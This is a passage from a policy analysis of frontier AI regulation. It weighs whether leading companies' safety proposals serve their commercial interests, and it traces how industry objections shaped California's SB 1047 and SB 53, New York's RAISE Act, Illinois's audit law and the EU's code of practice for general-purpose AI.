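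### Would the leaders' proposals entrench them?

Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models worry instead that the leading companies are asking for rules that only the leaders can easily follow. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, among the competitors that have pushed back against the recent calls for regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that large frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so they would already meet the new legal minimum, while a smaller company would "build a department to reach" it.

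Critics also point to the timing. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that big American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Zuckerberg argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI would concentrate power in a few organisations, and that the most dangerous outcome would be leading companies keeping powerful models for themselves. Meta has its own interest in this argument, since it is again releasing open-weight models. The first is Muse Glimmer (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

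The leading companies reply that the rules they propose would not apply to small companies. Lehane would apply them to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier. Lehane also argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now largely write their own. Lehane says safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and notes that OpenAI has signed a letter supporting open models.

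The exemption addresses much of the complaint about fixed costs. Suppose Anthropic's proposed duties cost $20 million a year. A startup with $50 million in revenue would be exempt. A company that had just reached $500 million would pay 4% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.04%. The burden would be heaviest for a mid-sized challenger, which is probably a greater threat to the leaders than a startup. But training frontier models is so expensive that $20 million would rarely decide whether such a company survived. A requirement that delayed its releases by several months could do much more damage.

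The assurance about open models is harder to assess, because a rule can disadvantage them without mentioning them. Anthropic's most severe remedy would let an agency require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which an open-weight developer cannot do for downloaded copies. Anthropic would also consider active safeguards when judging risk, and OpenAI wants evaluators to examine a system together with its safeguards. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it could fail an assessment that an equally capable closed model would pass.

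Whether this is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, there is good reason to demand more before release, because it can't be recalled afterward. Otherwise, the same demand would mostly protect closed developers from competition. The dispute over entrenchment is partly about the size of the risk, so exemptions for small companies cannot settle it.

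A narrower disagreement is over distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic wants developers to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models and to have channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Distillation can spread dangerous abilities and let a rival copy an expensive product cheaply. Either effect alone would give Anthropic a reason to want this provision.

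### How the statements compare with the predictions

Based on the models of competition, we would expect a leader to prefer duties that bind everyone over limits on only the most capable models, and a follower might resist tests before release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Anthropic as the current leader of the race. Its call for a slowdown is consistent with the prediction about leaders, because Amodei proposed that companies and countries slow down together, and the leader stays in front if everyone slows by the same amount.

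The followers are divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay, while Zuckerberg did not. If Meta is behind, its resistance to fixed reviews fits the prediction. But OpenAI, which Karpf also places behind Anthropic, wants the government to test models before release. The companies' business models may explain the split better than their places in the race do. Meta distributes open weights and wants to get its systems to billions of people quickly, so delaying or withdrawing a release would be especially awkward for it.

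Amodei and Zuckerberg also describe the danger differently, and in the race models that difference alone would be a reason to disagree. Amodei wrote of serious risks from cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. Zuckerberg noted that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he proposed adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Each view also suits the company that holds it, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the belief shaped the company's policy or followed from it.

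The predictions about particular reasons for wanting a standard give somewhat clearer results:

- **A defence in court.** A company with this motive should fight for a safe harbour. Anthropic wrote that following a federal law should give a developer no immunity, no safe harbour and no presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. Legal protection is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's proposal, and only a possible one for OpenAI's.
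- **One rule instead of many.** OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. But it would take three state laws as the starting point and add to them, so it is offering a text at least as demanding as the ones it would replace. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework, and even then only for specific functions. It seems to value simplicity less than OpenAI does.
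- **Burdening competitors.** The exemptions for small developers count against this motive, but not by much. A company worried about Google or Meta loses little by exempting a startup.
- **Stopping others from undercutting it.** Anthropic and OpenAI both want penalties that would bind their main American rivals, as this explanation predicts. The proposals do less about foreign developers, though both companies discuss cooperation abroad.

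Microsoft has, unusually, both complained about vague rules and proposed restrictive ones. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current American patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", while its 2023 blueprint proposed licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them. This suggests that the complaint about vagueness is sincere, though the evidence would be stronger if Microsoft had made both statements at the same time and about the same law.

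### What would count as evidence of motive

A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motive, because it would often give the same reasons whatever its motive was. A company that stands to profit from a rule, like the bootleggers in Yandle's account, can make the Baptists' moral argument itself.

A company's public call for regulation may be only weak evidence of its motives. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to want regulation for safety or for commercial advantage. If 90% of safety-minded companies and 80% of self-interested ones would publicly call for regulation, hearing the call should raise the observer's estimate that the company is safety-minded only from 50% to 53%. If half of the safety-minded companies but only a tenth of the self-interested ones would support a rule that delayed their own product, support for that rule should raise the estimate from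 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an observer should look for behaviour that is much more common in one kind of company than in the other.

The two motives often lead to the same actions, which makes such behaviour hard to find. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for slower development, but allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic's safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other, partly because a reputation for managing risk builds investor confidence. If so, it makes little sense to ask which motive is real until the company has to choose between them.

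A developer's actions can reveal what it wants when they involve a sacrifice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the principles it wants in law, which are informative to the extent that the company gave something up to take them. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without waiting for others to do the same. That delay is better evidence than a call for regulation, because time is valuable in a race. It is still hard for outsiders to interpret, since a delay also lets engineers fix ordinary faults and only the company knows when the product would otherwise have been ready.

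Political spending is also costly, but it is weaker evidence of motive. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's policy proposals. The promise shows that the company badly wants them adopted, but a company seeking an advantage over its competitors would also be willing to pay.

It also helps to compare what a company says to different audiences. For example, a legislator who read about audits in Google's white paper and a customer who read Walker's summary of them could form different ideas of what the company would accept. In his essay, Zuckerberg argued for close cooperation with government, and in a phone call that month he asked President Trump for light-touch appointees to a proposed regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The two positions are compatible, but someone who read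 only the essay would not have learned that Meta cared who would run the regulator.

A company should change its position in response to new evidence about risk, so a change is not always a sign of insincerity. When Lehane endorsed four California bills in September, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, the stated reason was a recent jump in capabilities. But a shift in public opinion or in a bill's chances of passing might also change a company's position, and one statement is not enough to show which was the cause. If it was capabilities, OpenAI should keep supporting similar duties where they are less popular and after political pressure eases.

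A developer's support for a rule that would bind it is the most direct evidence of what it wants, provided the rule requires something new. The Next Web's complaint about OpenAI's list also applies here, because a company gives up little by endorsing a legal duty to do what it already does. Mandatory government testing before release would require more, since the company would no longer decide alone whether to submit a model. Anthropic's proposals for randomly assigned evaluators and bans on further releases would require even more. But its framework presents both as options, so a legislature could adopt a much weaker version and still claim to be following Anthropic's advice.

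Meta is voluntarily giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to check each release against them. Zuckerberg described this as a limit on his authority as chief executive, but acknowledged that, as founder, he controls the company. Outsiders would learn more from the board refusing a release than from the announcement.

Researchers could apply a stricter test by asking each company which of its own past releases its preferred law would have delayed or blocked. A company that named one and still supported the law would be accepting a restriction whose effects it could estimate fairly well. If the law would have delayed or blocked none of them, the models may have been safe, or the company may have written its proposal so that they would pass. An independent evaluator with access to the original test results could help determine which.

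## US state laws: from a duty of care to published safety plans

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI since 2025. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Companies wrote letters about these bills while legislators were still revising them, so readers can compare the companies' requests with the final bills.

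Three questions help to judge whether opposition changed a rule:

- Did the text change after the objection?
- Did it change in the direction the objector asked for?
- Would other causes have been enough to produce the same change?

A bill can change after an objection for unrelated reasons. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 shows that legislators had amended SB 1047 six times between 20 March and 5 June, before Anthropic listed its demands in late July. Other causes are the hardest to rule out, because academics and members of Congress also criticised the bill.

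### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered similar damage from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and other harms of comparable gravity.

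A developer would have had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down promptly, before starting to train it;
- write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol", which is a safety framework under another name;
- take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and not release one that did;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
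- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, within 72 hours according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

The bill's central duty was vague, since nobody could be sure in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable. But to meet it, developers would have had to write protocols specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them.

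### Too vague, too restrictive, or the wrong government

Anthropic (2024) made both complaints on 23 July, when it told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. It called the mandate of a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, "broad yet vague" because the agency would have to define standards in a field without settled practices. It also wanted to delete the catch-all category of comparable harms. The provisions it considered too restrictive included large penalties before any harm had occurred, the 72-hour deadline and court orders to delete a model.

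The letter drew on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, which the company's leaders had worked on for months. Applying the framework to a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". If a developer cannot write an unambiguous standard for itself, a new agency would probably struggle to write one for the whole industry.

However, Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency rather than give it a more precise mandate, and to let companies decide what to put in their safety plans. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of a company's plan would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Reasonable care is also a vague standard. The main difference is that a court would apply it only after a catastrophe.

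Anthropic preferred to have a court interpret a vague duty after an accident rather than have a regulator explain it in advance, partly because it doubted that the agency would know enough about frontier models. In theory, a developer should often prefer the regulator. Anthropic's proposal would also have made penalties much rarer. Its objection to vagueness was therefore partly about who would interpret the law and partly about the burden. It did ask for precision on some narrower points, such as a clear spending threshold for when a "fine-tuned" model, one adapted through further training, would count as a new model.

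Other companies complained more about restrictiveness. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Google argued that some duties were technically infeasible and that the bill could punish developers who had acted responsibly. Meta raised both kinds of objection, saying that the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist (vagueness) and that it threatened open models (restrictiveness).

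OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. California could not have met this last objection by redrafting the bill. A company that wants federal regulation may object as much to a precise state law as to a vague one.

Besides companies, the bill's critics included the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. In an August letter, House Science Committee Democrats supported some provisions and cited Meta's decision not to release a model in the EU. The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company. Some people in the industry also disagreed with their employers about the danger. An analysis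 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill substantially on 15 August. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Its two letters and the final text show which requests succeeded:

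| What Anthropic asked for | Type of complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Too vague | Granted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Both | Granted |
| Set a clear threshold for fine-tuned models | Too vague | Mostly granted, at $10 million |
| Delete the catch-all category of harm | Too vague | Refused |
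| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent danger | Too restrictive | Partly granted, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance |
| Remove references to perjury | Too restrictive | Granted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Too restrictive | Refused |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to check their customers | Too restrictive | Refused |
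| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Too restrictive | Refused |

Several clauses changed after Anthropic's letter and in the direction it wanted, so they pass the first two tests. The clause linking liability to the safety plan is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced the text. Many critics disliked the proposed agency, so Wiener might have dropped it without hearing from Anthropic. Legislators are less likely to have independently chosen the same detailed change to liability law three weeks after Anthropic proposed it.

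Wiener also narrowed the shutdown requirement after open-source developers worried about copies they could not control. In the final text, the requirement covers only models and copies that the developer controls.

The amendments changed some critics' positions more than others. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter written after the amendments.

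The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the amendments had made the bill more lenient, but they may have prevented larger losses.

### Why the governor vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because of how it selected the models to regulate. He argued that a model's cost and size do not show whether it is used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He thought the bill might therefore give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary but wanted adaptable rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

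These reasons only partly overlap with the companies' objections. Newsom did not mainly complain of vagueness, and a law that followed his point about smaller models could cover more developers. The trade group CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) summarises his concerns as the bill being "too broadly written and not appropriately risk based".

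SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still selects models by computing power, at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. If selecting models by size had been the decisive problem in 2024, he should have objected to SB 53 too. The two texts differ most in what they demand of developers, which suggests that the burden mattered more to the veto than Newsom's main stated reason implies.

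One innocent explanation for the difference is that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish documents than when it triggers a ban on release. In Diver's terms, misclassifying a model had become less harmful. Newsom also had an expert report by then, which answered part of his complaint about evidence.

The veto followed intense opposition and gave the opponents what they wanted, so it passes the first two tests, but it does not clearly pass the third. Academics and prominent members of his own party gave Newsom the same advice, and he may have had his own reasons to protect an industry important to California. The companies probably helped defeat the bill, but it is impossible to say whether he would have signed it without their objections.

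### SB 53 replaces the duty with disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a new approach. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), drew on research, historical cases and simulations. It outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims.

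SB 53, also by Wiener, put much of this into law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill was meant to carry out the report's recommendations and was much narrower than SB 1047. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and requires a short public report on each new frontier model. Fines can reach $1 million, according to Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026). The law creates no new duty of reasonable care and does not ban the release of dangerous models.

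Comparing SB 53 with Anthropic's 2024 requests gives mixed evidence of the company's influence. The law's 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047 but did not get. The law also resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's proposal in that developers publish plans they design themselves, and the state punishes them for misrepresenting or not following those plans.

SB 53 omits the third part of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made developers share liability if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. In August 2024, Anthropic warned that under transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 is therefore more lenient than what Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, proposed. Anthropic's objections cannot explain the omission, but opposition from companies that wanted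 less liability might.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, praising it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was a harsher description of SB 1047 than the one it gave Newsom after the August amendments, when it said each developer would decide the details of its safety plan. SB 1047 did require some specific steps, such as a shutdown capability and annual audits, but it didn't specify which dangerous-capability tests to run.

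Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, with safety and liability provisions traded away. A July 2025 draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several states had moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. If so, that controversy affected later bills before companies had written any letters about them.

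OpenAI wanted fewer sets of safety rules in 2025, though it did not oppose the idea of them. In August it asked Newsom for a kind of safe harbour, under which the state would treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had joined the EU's code of practice or agreed to work with the federal testing body.

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0 and the final version by 29–8. SB 1047, a much broader bill, had passed its final vote with almost the same support, 30–9, but the governor vetoed it and later signed SB 53.

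### New York keeps some of the stricter terms

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Technology companies lobbied against the act while Governor Kathy Hochul decided whether to sign it. Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the text with a version modelled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a compromise. Hochul made it a condition of her signature and signed the act on 19 December. The compromise removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced a threshold based on spending on computing power with California's threshold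 of $500 million in revenue.

Legislators kept or won several terms stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and a new state office will oversee compliance at the developers' expense. They must also describe their safety measures "in detail", while California asks them to describe their "approach". This last difference affects what the state can enforce. If a company promises only to "take appropriate measures", an inspector can hardly prove that it broke its promise.

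The removal of the deployment ban meets the first two tests of influence. The third is less clear, because New York had separate reasons to copy California. A common text lets a developer write one framework for both states. President Trump had also signed an executive order eight days earlier directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave Hochul a reason to prefer a law that was easier to defend.

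A wish for uniform laws explains well why the two states share a revenue threshold. It does not explain why New York moved towards California's weaker terms instead of asking California to adopt stronger ones, except that California had acted first. If industry pressure weakened SB 53, it could have indirectly weakened the RAISE Act too, even if Hochul only wanted to match an existing law.

OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the amended act, but some investors and free-market groups still opposed state rules of this kind. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz in September 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that proposals in California and New York risked imposing out-of-state costs that outweighed their local benefits. The R Street Institute included the RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of bad state policies. Their opposition is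 easier to explain by cost, or by a preference for federal law, than by a wish for clearer wording.

The dispute also moved into election campaigns. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million. In November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the bill, the network announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

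The announcement about Bores came after the legislature had passed the bill, so it cannot have affected that vote. Other legislators may have concluded from it that sponsoring a strict bill could lead to a campaign against them. It is also harder to determine what OpenAI wanted, because the company supported the final act while Brockman, its president, helped to fund the campaign against the sponsor.

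### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the act as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with similar duties to disclose safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

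NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors under the Illinois version will check whether a company follows its own published framework. Under SB 1047, auditors would also have had to assess whether the company met a general duty of reasonable care. The clearer test in Illinois removes one of Anthropic's main worries about the SB 1047 audits.

Comparing the two texts helps distinguish a complaint about vagueness from one about burden. Both require annual audits, which cost money, but the Illinois bill defines more precisely what is audited. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's support is some evidence that its earlier complaint about vague audits was sincere. The comparison is imperfect, because the Illinois audits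 are also more lenient in letting each company write the standard that its auditor will apply.

That arrangement gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises to run a named test for biological weapons on every new model, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both skip the test, the auditor can easily find a violation at the first company but may find none at the second. Unless the state requires detail, a company may be worse off in an audit for having made the more useful promise.

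Trade groups objected to the standards involved and to the bill's effects on liability and open-source work. The audits remained despite these objections, so they fail the first test of influence. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to AnIntent, citing NBC News. Developers did get time to prepare, because the framework and audit duties begin a year after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Without evidence that a company asked for this delay, it should not be attributed to lobbying, since independent auditors also need time to develop their methods.

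California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would in its original form have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a safe harbour, meaning that a certified developer could use the certificate as a defence if an injured person sued. Illinois requires the audit but does not offer this protection in return.

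### How the texts compare

The three laws require much less of developers than SB 1047, but they differ from one another:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty of care** | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |
| **Power to stop a release** | Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk, enforceable in court | None | None; the June 2025 text had a similar ban | None |
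| **Required plan** | Detailed, published and open to outside checking | Published framework describing the developer's approach | Published framework describing measures in detail | Published framework |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Independent audits** | Every year, against the bill's requirements | None | None | Every year, against the company's framework |
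| **Maximum fines** | 10% of the model's computing cost for a first harmful or imminently dangerous violation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million; originally $10 million and $30 million | $3 million |

The Illinois figure comes from da Costa, in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

The fines are small for these companies. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while New York's original maximum of $30 million would have been 6%. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million fine for a first harmful violation. As in the two-company race, penalties this low may not deter a company that could gain far more by releasing a model early, though it would also risk its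 reputation.

Ordinary negligence law still applies in all three states, so developers can be sued even without a new duty of care. SB 1047's supporters argued that the law already required reasonable care. The bill would have clarified developers' responsibility for harm that other people caused with their models and given the state a way to act before the harm occurred.

The laws may affect developers well beyond these states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws a national standard in practice, because developers will use the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the Illinois law as part of a growing patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, because the main duties are similar but the deadlines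 and audit requirements differ. OpenAI's proposed federal law would remove these differences.

### Industry pressure or unsettled practice?

One reading of this history is that companies used their influence to replace a binding duty with paperwork. Another is that legislators learned from a flawed bill and chose disclosure because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best.

Several researchers support disclosure on its merits. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to generate evidence that will improve later laws. The Carnegie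 report does not consider SB 53 sufficient, and calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents.

Schuett and colleagues had also recommended fairly abstract requirements for safety frameworks in 2024, before California changed course. This similarity makes it harder to dismiss disclosure as something companies invented to protect themselves. But the experts have close links to the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's expert group and write the Carnegie report, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has moved to OpenAI. These later jobs do not show that the earlier advice was biased, but they make it weaker evidence of what people unconnected to the companies would recommend.

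Uncertainty about good practice is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test or set a fixed pass mark. It may also justify removing the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, if regulators could not measure that risk reliably. But it does little to explain the lower fines in New York, because a state does not need to know the best test for biological weapons to impose a heavy fine on a company that lies about its results or conceals an accident.

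It also doesn't fully explain why SB 53 left out the liability that Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's main argument was that developers know more than the government about which precautions work. If practice is unsettled, making developers pay for harm could give them a reason to find better precautions without telling them what to do. Legislators could have rejected the idea for other reasons, such as the slowness of courts or a fear that vague liability would make developers too cautious.

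Industry pressure only partly explains the state laws. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois required audits that California had removed a year earlier. By then, industry was no longer united, as the two leading developers supported the audits while trade groups opposed parts of the bill.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Safety practices were unsettled, which made disclosure a sensible basis for the laws, and opposition probably helped remove liability and reduce penalties that could have accompanied it. The evidence that opposition mattered is stronger for New York's fines and specific clauses of SB 1047 than for the veto of that bill, because the governor had many advisers and more than one reason for rejecting it. A future amendment could help separate the explanations. As testing methods mature, the argument from unsettled practice would justify more specific duties,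 so companies that had relied on that argument should become more willing to accept them.

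## The European Union: general duties, a voluntary code and late technical standards

California, New York and Illinois wrote their main safety duties for developers into statute, but the EU put broad duties in its AI Act and left experts and standards committees to work out how developers could comply. Much of the European argument about vagueness and burden therefore began after the Act passed.

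### Two ways to fill in the Act

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have four more duties. Article 55, which the European Commission reprinted in the first draft of its code of practice, requires them to:

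- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

A developer could not tell from this text how much protection is adequate, and few standardised protocols for testing dangerous capabilities existed in 2024. The Act addresses this with a voluntary code of practice that describes in more detail how a provider can comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Maltese data protection authority's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025).

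The Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety component in a medical device. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail for these duties. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a type of product safety law and relies heavily on such standards.

A company gains a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, but not by following the code. The European Union's legislators wrote in 2026 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". The maker of a hiring tool can therefore eventually get more legal certainty than a frontier developer, unless a harmonised standard for models replaces the code.

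### How the code changed between drafts

The Commission released drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act had set a deadline of 2 May. The drafters received 427 submissions before they began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and they also held workshops for model providers, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

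Four subjects show how the text moved:

| Subject | First draft | Third draft | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the Commission's AI Office | An independent assessment, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" | A firmer duty with an explicit exception |
| Publication | Publish the safety framework and the report on each model, with sensitive parts removed | Publish information where this is necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk | Less demanding |
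| Security of unreleased models | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, with the level left open | At least level 3 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, or an equivalent | More precise and probably more demanding |
| Performance indicators | Planned for later drafts | Dropped in favour of stronger reporting duties | Less measurable |

The security measure became clearer but no easier to meet. Developers could not tell from the first draft whether to prepare for amateur hackers or foreign intelligence services. Under the third draft, they had to be able to stop well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders. If the drafters had simply given in to pressure from developers, they would probably have made this measure more lenient too.

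The change to publication looks more clearly like a concession. The first draft would have had developers publish their documents unless they had a good reason to withhold something, while the third would have had them publish only if there was a good reason to do so. The AI Office would still receive a report on every model, so the public lost more than the regulator did. In November, the drafters had asked how burdensome publication would be, given that developers already commonly published model cards. A company that already publishes such documents would have little extra paperwork, so any strong objection is more likely to concern trade secrets or the risk that a plaintiff will use the document in court.

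Civil society groups wanted the opposite changes. According to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation and others objected that the third draft weakened disclosure and retreated from outside evaluation as the default. They also thought its definition of systemic risk was too narrow and wanted stronger protection for human rights. The final code did not restore the first draft's wording on disclosure or evaluation. It still lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and it provides for published summaries instead of full reports.

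WITNESS's complaint about outside evaluation is only partly fair to the drafters. Even in the first draft, they called for independent assessment only "as appropriate" and asked readers when it might be "counterproductive or unnecessary". They also worried that there were too few qualified evaluators. An exception for safe models follows from those doubts, but its effect depends on who decides that a model is safe. If the developer decides, a company that most needs outside evaluation may exempt itself.

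The drafters also had an innocent reason to drop the performance indicators. They wanted measures specific enough for providers to understand how to meet them, without relying on metrics that companies could satisfy without becoming safer. The experiments with finance executives suggest that this fear was reasonable.

The publication change meets two of the three tests used for the US state laws, since it came after companies had commented and went in the direction that a company seeking less disclosure would want. The third test, ruling out other causes, is harder to meet here than for SB 1047. Anthropic's letter on that bill matches particular clauses that California's legislators then rewrote, while the European drafters were weighing hundreds of submissions from groups that disagreed. The Commission openly acknowledged industry's role, however. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code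 is aligned with their needs," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### Who signed and who refused

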